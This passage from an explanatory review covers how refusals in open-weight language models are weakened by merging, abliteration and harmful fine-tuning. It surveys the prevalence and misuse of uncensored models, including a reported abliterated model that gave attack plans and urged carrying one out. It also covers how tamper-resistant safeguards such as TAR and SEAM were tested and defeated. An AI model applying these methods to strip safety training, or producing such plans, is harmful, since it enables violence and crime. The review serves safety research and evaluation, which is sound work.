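$$\big[(1-\lambda)A_2 + \lambda B_2\big]\big[(1-\lambda)A_1 + \lambda B_1\big] = (1-\lambda)^2 A_2A_1 + \lambda(1-\lambda)(A_2B_1 + B_2A_1) + \lambda^2 B_2B_1$$

where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are one model's layers and $B_1$ and $B_2$ the other's. At $\lambda = 0.5$, each parent's own computation has a weight of only a quarter. The other half consists of cross terms, in which a layer from one model reads the output of a layer from the other. Neither parent ever computed those.

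Refusal may also have a threshold. Suppose a model refuses whenever the component along $r$ exceeds 2, and a blatant request produces 5 while a borderline one produces 2.5. At $\lambda = 0.3$ these fall to 3.5 and 1.75, so the merged model answers the borderline request but still refuses the blatant one. It answers the blatant request only once $\lambda$ reaches 0.6. Real models don't have a sharp cut-off, but a test set of blatant requests could still miss the early loss of refusals on borderline ones.

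There is little direct evidence on partial ablation. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports attack success rates on HarmBench of 14.5% for an unedited model, 55.5% for the study's own abliterated version and 82.5% for a publicly available one. The study's version used LoRA, which adds a small low-rank correction to each chosen matrix. The study calls the loss of safety from abliteration "tunable", but three results from two different methods do not establish how safety changes with the degree of ablation, and the 55.5% result does not correspond to any known $\lambda$.

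### One unsafe parent

*Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) showed that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the merged model less safe. Roy and colleagues cite it for the stronger claim that merged models are badly misaligned even when every parent model is safe, but the paper's subtitle and other papers' descriptions of it don't support this reading.

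Roy and colleagues also ran their own merges, using parent models that differed in safety. On Llama 3 8B, they combined an instruction-tuned model, a model with extra safety training, and two task experts. The instruction-tuned model gave toxic replies 18.4% of the time, the safety-trained model 6.1%, and the two experts 25.8% and 24.1%. Naively averaging the models gave a merge with a rate of 22.7%, above the 18.6% mean of the four parents' rates. The researchers concluded from reading transcripts that ordinary merges tend to inherit the behaviour of the most permissive expert. The measured effect was milder, since the merge was still less toxic than either expert. None of the parents was an uncensored model, and a toxicity rate doesn't measure refusals directly.

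### Parents that all refuse

Zhe and colleagues fine-tuned six chat models from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma families on five harmless tasks: two sets of general instructions, two of coding and one of mathematics. They merged every pair of each model's five fine-tunes, ten merges per model, and tested the merges on the plain harmful requests of AdvBench, a standard test set. On a scale where 1 means every request succeeded, the average attack success rate was 0 for both Llama 2 models, 0.01 for Llama 3 8B, 0.03 for Qwen 7B, and 0.04 for DeepSeek 7B and Gemma 7B.

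This result is unsurprising given the task-vector formula. The common ancestor was a chat model that already refused, so every merge included its safety training at full strength, and the harmless fine-tunes had barely weakened it. The averages could still include a bad merge, since nine merges at zero and one at 0.4 would also average 0.04. AdvBench requests are also openly harmful, so the result doesn't show how these merges handle borderline ones.

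It also applies only to models that nobody prepared with merging in mind. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that someone can prepare models that look safe on their own but become unsafe when merged.

### When refusal crowds out another skill

A merged model can still refuse even if one of its parents doesn't. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one version of Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model, to sort medical prompts into four levels of harm, and another to refuse jailbreak prompts. They then merged the two with equal weights, using four methods. All figures are percentages.

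| Model | Correct harm level | Jailbreak prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Classification fine-tune | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal fine-tune | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Linear merge | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| SLERP merge | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| TIES merge | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

The classification fine-tune refused almost none of the jailbreak prompts, but every merge that included it refused more than 80%. The merges' classification accuracy fell below the 25% expected from guessing. The linear merge halved both task vectors, but the merged model kept 92% of the refusal rate and only 16% of the classification accuracy, rather than about half of each.

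Choudhary and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the difference in length between the two task vectors. The vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.011, so they were not cancelling each other out, but the refusal vector was four to five times as long in every layer. If one of two perpendicular vectors is 4.5 times as long as the other, their average has a cosine of 0.98 with the longer one and 0.22 with the shorter. TIES and DARE-TIES increase the imbalance because they resolve conflicts in favour of larger changes.

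The refusal fine-tune had also seen about 29 times as much data, so the team retrained it on the same number of examples as the classifier. Under linear, SLERP and TIES merging, classification stayed at 10.5% or lower. Under DARE-TIES, the earlier result reversed. Classification rose to 20.0%, and refusals fell to 29.2%, about the level of the starting model. This gives some support to the size explanation, but the retrained model also refused less often by itself (77.0%), and the team did not try the cleaner test of rescaling the two vectors to equal length. The experiment covers one pair of skills in a billion-parameter model. If size matters this much, an uncensored fine-tune that changed the weights a lot should damage a merge more than one that changed them a little.

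### An instruct model merged with its base

Some developers publish both an instruct model and its pretrained base. Merging the two weakens the instruct model's safety training, because that training is part of the task vector. But there is a legitimate reason to merge them. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found that instruction tuning makes models overconfident and that merging with the base restores some of the lost calibration. For the larger Gemma 3 models, the best merges also beat the instruct model by more than four percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

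They tested the safety of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B while varying $\lambda$ from 0 (the base model) to 1 (the instruct model). ToxiGen is based on hateful language, and a higher score is safer. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge, so a lower score is safer. The table also includes Gemma's scores on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions on things like length and format.

| $\lambda$ | Gemma ToxiGen | Gemma WMDP | Gemma IFEval | Qwen ToxiGen | Qwen WMDP |
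|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 19.4 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 57.8 | 35.5 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 47.5 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 55.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 76.2 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (instruct) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 77.1 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

ToxiGen scores are far from linear in the base model's share of the merge. A Gemma merge with only 10% of the base model loses about two-thirds of the ToxiGen gain from instruction tuning, but less than 2% of the IFEval gain. A Qwen merge with the same share loses the whole ToxiGen gain. Hu and colleagues suggest $\lambda = 0.5$ as a sensible default for accuracy and calibration, but Gemma's ToxiGen score is back at the base model's level there, so someone who follows this advice could lose the safety gain without noticing.

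The two safety tests concern hateful language (ToxiGen) and what a model knows (WMDP). Neither measures refusals, so the sweep can't show at what $\lambda$ a merged model starts answering harmful requests. Raising $\lambda$ past 1 wouldn't give a user a safer model either, because general ability collapses there. Gemma's IFEval score fell from 75.4% at $\lambda = 1.1$ to 10.3% at $\lambda = 2$.

### Does the base model set a safety floor?

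Hu and colleagues argue that these losses add no new risk because the public can already download the base model, which has not had full safety training. They call the base model a "safety floor" and say that any merge with it is inherently at least as safe.

Their own results don't fully support this claim. All nine Qwen merges scored below the base on ToxiGen (57.8 to 59.3, against 60.3), and all nine Gemma merges showed more hazardous knowledge than the base (57.2 to 58.8, against 56.2). The gaps are small and may be noise, but even small gaps shouldn't appear if the claim holds "inherently".

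A bigger problem is that the argument defines safety only by what a model is willing to say. A person seeking harmful help also needs a model that follows instructions. On IFEval, the Gemma base scores 19.4% and the merge at $\lambda = 0.9$ scores 76.2%. If such a merge had also lost many of its refusals, which nobody has measured, it would be more useful for misuse than either parent, because the base is hard to direct and the instruct model refuses.

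The argument partly holds for a skilled attacker, who could prompt a base model with worked examples or fine-tune it, so the merge mostly saves effort. It is weaker for everyone else, and it doesn't apply when the developer has released only the instruct model. Hu and colleagues caution that anyone who uses a merge of this kind should first test its safety thoroughly.

### Merging to keep refusals

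Merging can also restore safety. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning reduces the loss of safety and improves performance on the new task. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) introduces MergeAlign, which interpolates between the weight changes that made a model an expert in medicine or finance and those that aligned it. The merged models were much safer and lost little or no expertise.

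Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, merge only the layers that seem to need it. For each layer they take the difference between an aligned model's weights and an unaligned one's, $V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}$, and use it to define

$$C = \frac{VV^\top}{\lVert V \rVert_F}, \qquad \rho = \cos(\Delta W_f,\; C\,\Delta W_f)$$

Here $\Delta W_f$ is the fine-tuned LoRA update, and $\lVert V \rVert_F$ is the overall size of $V$. The matrix $C$ is a relative of $rr^\top$. If $V$ had rank one, $C$ would keep a single direction, just as $rr^\top$ does; in general it keeps many, weighted by how much alignment changed them. A low $\rho$ means that the update points mostly away from those directions. When $\rho$ falls below a threshold, SafeMERGE blends the update with that of a model fine-tuned on safe replies:

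$$\Delta W = \alpha\,\Delta W_f + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_s$$

SafeMERGE was tested with four models on mathematics and medical questions. On Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning on mathematics raised the share of harmful replies on DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests, from 11.3% to 28.3%. SafeMERGE lowered it to 8.8% and left accuracy in mathematics at 78.5%, compared with 78.2% for the fine-tuned model. It reduced harmful replies in all eight combinations of model and task, and in six of them it made the model safer than the original chat model. Choosing which layers to merge by how far they had moved, instead of by direction, lowered accuracy on the same mathematics test to 42.1%.

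AlignMerge builds safety into the calculation of the merge itself. With the notation simplified, it looks for the change $\delta$ to an aligned model $\theta_0$ that minimises

$$\sum_k w_k \lVert \delta - \tau_k \rVert^2 + a\,\lVert P\delta \rVert^2 + b\,\max\{0,\; S_{\min} - S(\theta_0 + \delta)\}^2$$

The first term keeps the merge close to the experts. The second penalises movement in the directions $P$ selects as most important for safety, and the third applies if a safety score $S$ drops below a set minimum. With $a = b = 0$, the best $\delta$ is a weighted average of the task vectors, so AlignMerge becomes an ordinary merge. On Llama 3 8B, 8.3% of the full AlignMerge model's replies were toxic, compared with 22.7% for naive averaging, and the two merges scored the same on following instructions. Toxicity rose to 14.7% without the second term and to 13.9% without the third.

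AlignMerge also beat SafeMERGE (11.8%) and MergeAlign (10.5%) in that test, but those comparisons need some care. Roy and colleagues say SafeMERGE replaces whole layers, whereas Djuhera and colleagues blend them. Roy and colleagues also credit MergeAlign to Hammoud and colleagues. They concede that AlignMerge relies heavily on one safety score, which measures how cleanly safe and unsafe prompts separate inside the model.

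Both methods help a developer who wants to keep refusals, but they don't stop anyone from removing them, because a plain average of the models' weights is still an option.

### How much is known about merges with uncensored models

None of these recent studies merges a model that refuses with a published uncensored variant at several values of $\lambda$ and counts the refusals. The experiments by Hammoud and colleagues come closest in purpose, but they date from 2024. Durability test suites mostly omit merging and do not provide this measurement either.

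Some indirect evidence comes from the reverse operation. RESTA, which Djuhera and colleagues compared with SafeMERGE, subtracts an unsafe model's task vector from a fine-tuned model to make it safer. It reduced harmful replies on DirectHarm in all eight of their combinations. For the Llama 3.1 model trained on mathematics, harmful replies fell from 28.3% to 11.9%, and accuracy fell from 78.2% to 74.2%. An unsafe model's task vector therefore seems to affect refusals in related models. Adding the vector should weaken refusals, though the size of the effect could be quite different because the effects of merging are not linear.

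For an abliterated variant, the identity gives the exact change to the weights, but not how many refusals will remain. There is no such identity for an uncensored fine-tune. The best available guide is the relative size of the task vectors, and the only evidence for using it comes from the one experiment with a very small model.

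## How widely are such modified models used?

Anyone can download thousands of uncensored models for free, mostly from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. Published counts range from about 5,000 to well over 10,000, though they measure different things. Nobody knows how many people use these models, because a downloaded model runs on the user's own computer, where its developer can't observe it.

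### Searching by name and tag

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored", "jailbreak" or some form of "abliterated". Data collection ended on 9 September 2025. After removing duplicates and models that don't write text, but keeping doubtful cases, Sokhansanj counted 8,608 repositories (Hugging Face's folders for storing models) from 1,303 accounts.

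Hugging Face hosted over 2 million models at the time, so these made up about 0.4% of the total. Together they had 43.1 million recorded downloads, slightly more than the 38.4 million for one popular unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Download figures were missing for about a tenth of the repositories.

Roughly half of the repositories held variants of Meta's Llama models. After March 2025, Qwen's share rose from 16.6% to 32.1% and Google's Gemma rose from 4.2% to 11.9%, while Microsoft's Phi fell from 3.5% to 1.4%. Sokhansanj suggests that Phi's safeguards may be harder to remove, but declining interest in Phi would produce the same figures.

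Five accounts received 60.6% of the downloads, and twenty received 85.8%. Several of the largest seem to belong to individuals who convert and host other people's models in bulk, so the concentration partly reflects who repackages models rather than who removes their refusals. Repositories labelled as quantised copies made up 47.5% of the total but received only 10.1% of downloads.

A keyword search can also include models whose refusals nobody altered. For example, "roleplay" was one of the search terms, and it can match a model built for interactive fiction. The search would also miss a modified model with an innocuous name and no description.

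### Tracing where models come from

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, tried to reduce this reliance on names. They mapped which models and datasets each model came from, then trained a neural network to classify every model partly by those links. For instance, they could infer that a model was uncensored if its maker had trained it on a dataset of toxic replies, even if its description didn't mention refusals. On models with known labels, their method was right 98.9% of the time, compared with 74.2% for keyword matching.

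Researchers identified 11,598 uncensored models among 17,104 candidates, using data up to July 2025. But most of the candidates came from keyword searches, so the count could miss unlabelled merges.

Their definition is also wider than the one used here, because it includes models that nobody trained to refuse. Seven of the ten most downloaded models on their list are ordinary releases from the developers Mistral and EleutherAI. Those seven account for about 40% of all downloads in the set, based on the average downloads that Lin and colleagues report.

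Two annotators read the models' descriptions and files to work out how they were made. Lin and colleagues also gave 55 harmful prompts to a sample of models from each group and to the original models they were made from. The last two columns show the share of replies that contained no stock refusal phrase.

| Method | Models identified | Source models | Resulting models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 1,620 | 20.6% | 77.6% |
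| Abliteration | 548 | 12.5% | 68.0% |
| Merging | 744 | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Compression | 8,647 | 71.9% | 68.1% |

About three-quarters of the total are compressed copies, nearly all of them quantised. They behave much like the models they came from, so including them can count the same removal of refusals many times. Fewer than 3,000 entries came from a method that might have changed the model's refusals.

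Most of the parent models already answered most of the prompts, so the merging row does not test whether merging removes refusals. In one merge, the parents answered 85% and 47% of the prompts and the merged model answered 58%, below the midpoint of 66%.

### Newer counts of abliterated models

In May 2026, the US public radio network NPR reported in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. The article draws on research by the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha that the US Department of Homeland Security supports. The article credits NCITE with finding that abliterated models now outnumber those altered in other ways, but is less clear about who produced the 2024 and 2026 totals.

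In September, NCITE (2026) reported more than 5,000 abliterated models, up from none in 2023. NCITE describes the total as steadily rising, so its lower figure doesn't indicate a decline. It may come from an older search or a stricter count. Neither source explains its counting method.

Lin and colleagues had found about three times as many fine-tuned models as abliterated ones a year earlier. Abliteration may really have overtaken fine-tuning since then, helped by the automated tools. But Lin and colleagues counted compressed copies separately, whereas a search for "abliterated" would include every compressed copy with that word in its name. This difference in counting could explain part of the reversal. The tenfold growth since 2024 is probably more reliable than either total, provided the earlier and later counts came from the same kind of search.

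These counts exclude models that people edit but never publish. Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. Someone who runs a model on a series of rented machines may download it again each time, while a website can serve thousands of people from one copy. Hugging Face's figures also exclude downloads from other sites, and Lin and colleagues found a third of the uncensored models in their study on five other platforms.

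### The cost compared with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning was already a cheap way to remove refusals. Sokhansanj cites a team that used 2024 technology to remove most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. Arditi and colleagues estimated that projecting out the refusal direction in a model of that size would cost under $5. Most people who can run such a model could afford either method.

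The difference in skill and preparation probably matters more. Fine-tuning requires example replies and someone who can manage a training run. Projection requires prompts but no replies, and automated tools now do most of the work. Merging requires neither prompts nor replies, only an existing uncensored model.

Most users don't need to modify a model themselves. As *What does abliteration actually cost* points out, an average person can download one that someone else has modified. The remaining expense is the hardware to run it. Models of the most common size in Sokhansanj's collection, about 8 billion parameters, take up roughly 16 gigabytes and fit on a mid-range consumer graphics card. The largest open-weight models may need rented servers.

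### How modified models answer unsafe prompts

Sokhansanj tested 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 prompts. The selection covered the main model families and favoured large, recent models. Fifteen of the 20 had "abliterated" in their names, though some of these had also been fine-tuned. The paper doesn't break down the full collection by method, so the sample doesn't establish how common abliteration was overall.

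GPT-5 graded the replies. In a sample of 300, it agreed with Sokhansanj 99.7% of the time on whether the model had complied. Counting partial compliance, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. One unmodified model, a DeepSeek version of Qwen, complied with 39%, while the other four averaged about 14%.

Compliance with requests for harmful instructions rose from almost zero to over 75%. Compliance rose least for prompts that asked for biased content. Larger models were not consistently more compliant than smaller ones. Only about 3% of the modified models' replies were errors or nonsense, but that is weak evidence of the quality of the rest.

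The most compliant model was a merge, and it refused less often than one of its component models, which Sokhansanj tested separately. Sokhansanj takes this as a sign that merging can make uncensored models less safe, but another component may already have been more compliant than that one.

"Unsafe" had a broad meaning in this test. Some prompts concerned Chinese regulations, including a request for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. Many users outside China would consider it a fault if a model refused to write that poem.

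### Why people want models that don't refuse

False refusals are a common complaint in work that involves violence or crime. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* that current models refuse many legitimate military questions, particularly about violence, terrorism and military technology. Young (2025) writes in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* that refusals also hinder research in cognitive modelling, security analysis and adversarial testing. A model that refuses to write attacks is of little use for adversarial testing, or red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

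Fiction is another major reason. In the descriptions that Lin and colleagues examined, 3,446 models were advertised for sexual or other adult role-play and 2,369 for adult storytelling. Another 1,390 were for professional tasks such as coding, medical advice and offensive cybersecurity, where ordinary models are more likely to refuse.

Lin and colleagues call all of these uses "malicious functionalities", a label that covers medical questions and erotic stories written by and for adults as well as malware. In a survey of software on GitHub, a code-sharing site, they found 229 applications built on uncensored models, including document processors and voice assistants, and judged most of them benign. They classed 14 as malicious, all of which offered adult role-play or storytelling.

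### Documented misuse and feared misuse

The best-documented misuse involves commercial services. Lin and colleagues examined 188 websites that advertised uncensored AI and identified the underlying models for 65 of them. Of those 65 sites, 52 used at least one uncensored open-weight model. Sexual role-play was the most common service, offered on 37 sites, and ten sites offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play service with over 14,000 active users reportedly hosted prompts involving child sexual abuse. The service has begun to remove them, but some users have looked for ways around its rules.

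The same team searched three underground forums and found 32 listings involving uncensored models. Most of the listings promoted applications, but in others experienced users taught newcomers to build substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots. According to the listings, one of those chatbots, WormGPT, used GPT-J-6B, an early open-weight model that nobody had trained to refuse. Criminals therefore don't always need to remove refusals, although an older model is less capable.

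This evidence shows what services offer and what forum members recommend, but rarely what users did with the output or whether anyone was harmed.

There is much less evidence about terrorist use. NPR describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. Nobody quoted in the article confirms the claim or identifies the kind of model. The article also describes a cybercrime forum where one user wanted an AI model to make scam calls and another recommended an abliteration tool, but it presents such cases as anecdotes.

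Counter-terrorism researchers worry about what these models could lead to. NCITE organised the April 2026 demonstration for members of Congress and a larger one in September. In an example on the House Homeland Security Committee's website, NCITE asked two models to plan an attack on a public celebration. The censored model refused, and the abliterated model gave step-by-step instructions. At the September event, a congressional staffer asked an abliterated model for an attack plan, then asked whether to carry it out, and the model answered yes.

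Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, told NPR that he worries more about this encouragement than about the information, especially for someone with no other social connection. Hunter and Elson (2025) provide some experimental support for the value of refusals. In *AI-Driven Malevolent Creativity*, they found that a constrained AI tool suppressed harmful ideas when people used it to respond to a social threat. However, producing ideas in an experiment is different from planning an actual attack.

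Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works on terrorist use of technology, wants governments to treat the spread of abliterated models as a major national-security concern and track their distribution. Broekaert and Clarke, who studied how the Islamic State and its supporters adopt AI, are more measured, concluding that AI makes the worst cases more severe but only moderately worsens more likely ones, such as propaganda and operational planning. They also warn that small efficiency gains can add up, and describe open-source models as a problem that counter-terrorism agencies shouldn't overlook.

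The demonstrations show that abliterated models will answer, but they can't settle this disagreement. The published accounts don't compare the answers with what the same person could find through a search engine, or report whether an expert checked that the plans would work.

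## How is the durability of safeguards usually tested?

Researchers usually test durability by fine-tuning a safeguarded model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They stop after a set number of steps and measure how harmful and how capable the resulting model is. Several research groups have designed safeguards specifically to pass this test.

### The standard test

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* describes a test in which a defender releases a model with weights $\theta$ and an attacker with limited compute changes them to $\theta'$. The defender wants the model to stay capable and to score well on safety both before and after the attack. Without the capability requirement, a developer could make a perfectly durable model by overwriting its weights with noise. The attacker must also have far less compute than pretraining requires, since anyone with that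 much could train a model with no safeguard at all.

Developers of open-weight models have often published less than this. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers reported refusal rates for recent models as released, but a determined attacker can modify those models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found no public sign that developers comprehensively tested their models with the safeguards removed.

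Most tests also measure a model only at the start and end of the attack. A safeguard that fails at step 10 and one that lasts until step 400 could have the same score at step 500. *TamperTest* (2026) therefore tracks a model throughout fine-tuning. Its summary measure is the area under a curve of safety multiplied by capability, so a model scores lower if it becomes harmful or useless, and lower still if this happens early.

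### TAR: training against simulated attacks

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, is the method that *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* introduced in 2024. It starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard. In each round of training, it simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the current weights on harmful data, measures how the safeguard fared, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack will go worse. If $a(\theta)$ stands for the weights after attack $a$, the aim is

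$$\min_\theta \; w_1\,\mathbb{E}_a\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + w_2\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term averages a tamper-resistance loss over many simulated attacks. The second preserves the model's ordinary abilities by penalising errors on harmless text and any change in the residual stream on that text. The constants $w_1$ and $w_2$ set the balance between the two terms.

Computing the exact gradient of the first term would require backpropagating through every step of the simulated attack. TAR avoids this by writing the attacked weights as $a(\theta) = \theta + \delta$ and treating $\delta$, the change the attack made, as a constant. It can then use the gradient at the attacked weights as the gradient for the original weights.

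The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a lot. For hazardous knowledge, TAR's developers maximised entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability evenly over many possible next tokens. With this objective, the simulated attacker eventually failed throughout its run. Maximising the attacker's own loss, a more obvious choice, raised that loss sharply for only the first few steps, after which the attack recovered. For refusals, the developers used the loss from direct preference optimisation.

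They tested TAR against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks with different datasets, learning rates, optimisers and batch sizes. They added some of these attacks after earlier versions of the method failed against them. They reported resistance to hundreds of steps and gave 500 as an example of a reasonable limit. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, quote a stronger claim of 28 attacks and up to 5,000 steps, apparently from an earlier version of the paper.

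Most of this evidence concerns hazardous knowledge. For refusals, Qi and colleagues note, the paper reported only a marginal benefit.

### SEAM: making harmful training damage the model

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) presents a method called SEAM. An attacker can still fine-tune the model on harmful data, but this should ruin the model.

Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful data and $g_b$ the gradient of the loss on harmless data. SEAM adds the cosine between them to its training loss:

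$$L_{\text{sd}} = \cos(g_a, g_b)$$

Minimising this pushes the two gradients in opposite directions. An attacker who takes a small step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta\,g_a$, which changes the loss on harmless data by approximately

$$-\eta\,(g_a \cdot g_b)$$

The change in harmless loss is positive if the gradients oppose each other and negative if they point in similar directions, in which case the attack improves the model's general ability or at least leaves it unchanged. For example, if $g_a = (1, 0)$ and $g_b = (-0.6, 0.8)$, the dot product is $-0.6$, so every step raises the harmless loss by about $0.6\eta$.

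A short attack might not do enough damage this way, so SEAM has two more terms:

$$L = L_{\text{ul}} + \alpha L_{\text{up}} + \beta L_{\text{sd}}$$

$L_{\text{ul}}$ raises the model's loss on harmful answers, which forces the attacker to train for longer. $L_{\text{up}}$ trains the model to refuse the same requests. When Wang and colleagues left out $L_{\text{sd}}$, harmful fine-tuning barely affected general ability, which suggests that this term causes the collapse. Without $L_{\text{up}}$, the model performed near chance even before it was attacked.

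In one evaluation of SEAM, the default attack used 1,000 harmful examples and 250 steps. A model counted as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeded 10% while its average on four general tests stayed above 30%. By this definition, none of the attacks in the main comparison succeeded against SEAM on Llama-2 7B.

They also trained SEAM on seven categories of harm and attacked it with examples from the other categories. The table shows harmfulness and general ability, in percent, at three of the five learning rates they tried.

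| Attack | Unprotected: harm | Unprotected: ability | SEAM: harm | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 51.6 | 3.8 | 50.9 |
| Lowest learning rate | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| Middle learning rate | 79.2 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Highest learning rate | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The unprotected model became harmful and stayed capable, while the SEAM model broke down under stronger attacks. But after the weakest attack, the SEAM model scored 11.7% on harm and 49.7% on ability, which narrowly met the definition of a compromised model. Wang and colleagues still conclude that SEAM remains effective on unseen categories, and its harm score was less than half the unprotected model's.

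The SEAM paper also reports experiments in which attackers mixed harmful examples into harmless data. When a fifth of the data was harmful, the unprotected model's harmfulness reached 76.6% and the SEAM-protected model's reached 9.5%, with no real loss of ability in either. The paper leaves to future work attacks that optimise for a harmful task while preserving general ability, though an attacker who knew about SEAM would presumably try that first.

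### How small changes overturn a result

Qi and colleagues re-examined TAR and an older safeguard called RepNoise, which trains a model to make its internal representations of harmful material resemble random noise. They mostly used the kinds of attack that each safeguard's developers claimed it could resist, and still broke both.

In some cases, changing the order of the training examples was enough to defeat a safeguard. RepNoise's developers had fixed the order, so their attack gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran the attack five times. At two of the learning rates, the worst result was about as harmful as for a model with no safeguard.

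They repeated three of the original attacks on TAR in the same way. TAR's developers had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and that the third restored accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to about 45%, where guessing gives 25%. In the new runs, each attack raised accuracy above 60% at least once, close to the model's accuracy before TAR. The published figures fell within the range of the new ones, so the developers had not misreported them. But an attacker can run the same attack five times and keep the best result.

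Attacks also became more reliable when Qi and colleagues switched from the developers' own training code to a widely used public trainer. Raising the learning rate gradually at the start and lowering it gradually afterwards helped too. Without these changes, TAR's gradients exploded in the first few steps and seemed to damage the model. Qi and colleagues suspect that much of TAR's protection came from this instability, which resembles the weakness TAR's developers thought they had fixed by maximising entropy.

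Even the format of the questions could change the test result. The first public TAR model scored about 25% on the biology questions, so it appeared to have lost its knowledge of the subject. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45% without any fine-tuning. A second version fixed this but often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions, such as what microbiology is.

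TAR also had side effects that its original tests missed. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 74.4% to 1.5% in the first version and 4.8% in the second. Compliance with harmful requests on SORRY-Bench rose from 22.2% to 58.3% in the first version and 32.2% in the second, so training the model to lose dangerous knowledge had weakened its refusals.

The hazardous knowledge may still be in the model. Fine-tuning TAR on data it was meant to retain, which contained no hazardous biology, largely restored its score on the hazardous questions. For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough to restore much of the harmful behaviour.

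Averaging the results of many attacks can also hide the ones that succeed. Most of the 28 attacks on TAR were variations on one method, and only two used LoRA, which both teams found could get past the safeguard. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 25% and two raised it to 60%, the average would be only 27.5%. The safeguard would look effective, even though an attacker needs only one of the two successful attacks.

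Qi and colleagues argue that the claims were broader than the tests, but they don't conclude that the safeguards are worthless. Either might make attacks harder for some attackers or reduce accidental damage from ordinary fine-tuning. Overly broad claims seem to be common. A review by Casper and colleagues found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best safeguards lasted only several hundred when other teams attacked them.

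### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to make such comparisons fairer. Instead of choosing one configuration for each attack, they search for the one that works best against each model. They tested 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with added safeguards, against these nine attacks:

| Attack | Data | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful full fine-tuning | Harmful requests and answers | All weights |
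| Harmful LoRA fine-tuning | Harmful requests and answers | Low-rank corrections |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | Harmful examples in French | All weights |
| Backdoor jailbreak-tuning | Harmful examples with a trigger phrase | Low-rank corrections |
| Style-modulation jailbreak-tuning | Harmful examples in a neutral-sounding frame | Low-rank corrections |
| Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning | Harmful examples presented as educational | Low-rank corrections |
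| Benign full fine-tuning | Text from books | All weights |
| Benign LoRA fine-tuning | Text from books | Low-rank corrections |
| Embedding attack | Harmful requests | Extra input vectors at run time |

The first eight are forms of fine-tuning. The embedding attack optimises a few artificial vectors that are fed to the model along with the request, and it doesn't change the weights.

For each model and each fine-tuning attack, Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials with different settings, or 6,720 in all. They used one fixed configuration for the embedding attack because each run took so much computation. They discarded any trial in which the model lost more than 10% of its original accuracy on MMLU-Pro, and kept the most harmful of the rest. In the earlier formula for the worst case, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $H$ is the StrongREJECT score, a rating from 0 to 1 of how far a reply complies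 with a harmful request and how specific and convincing it is.

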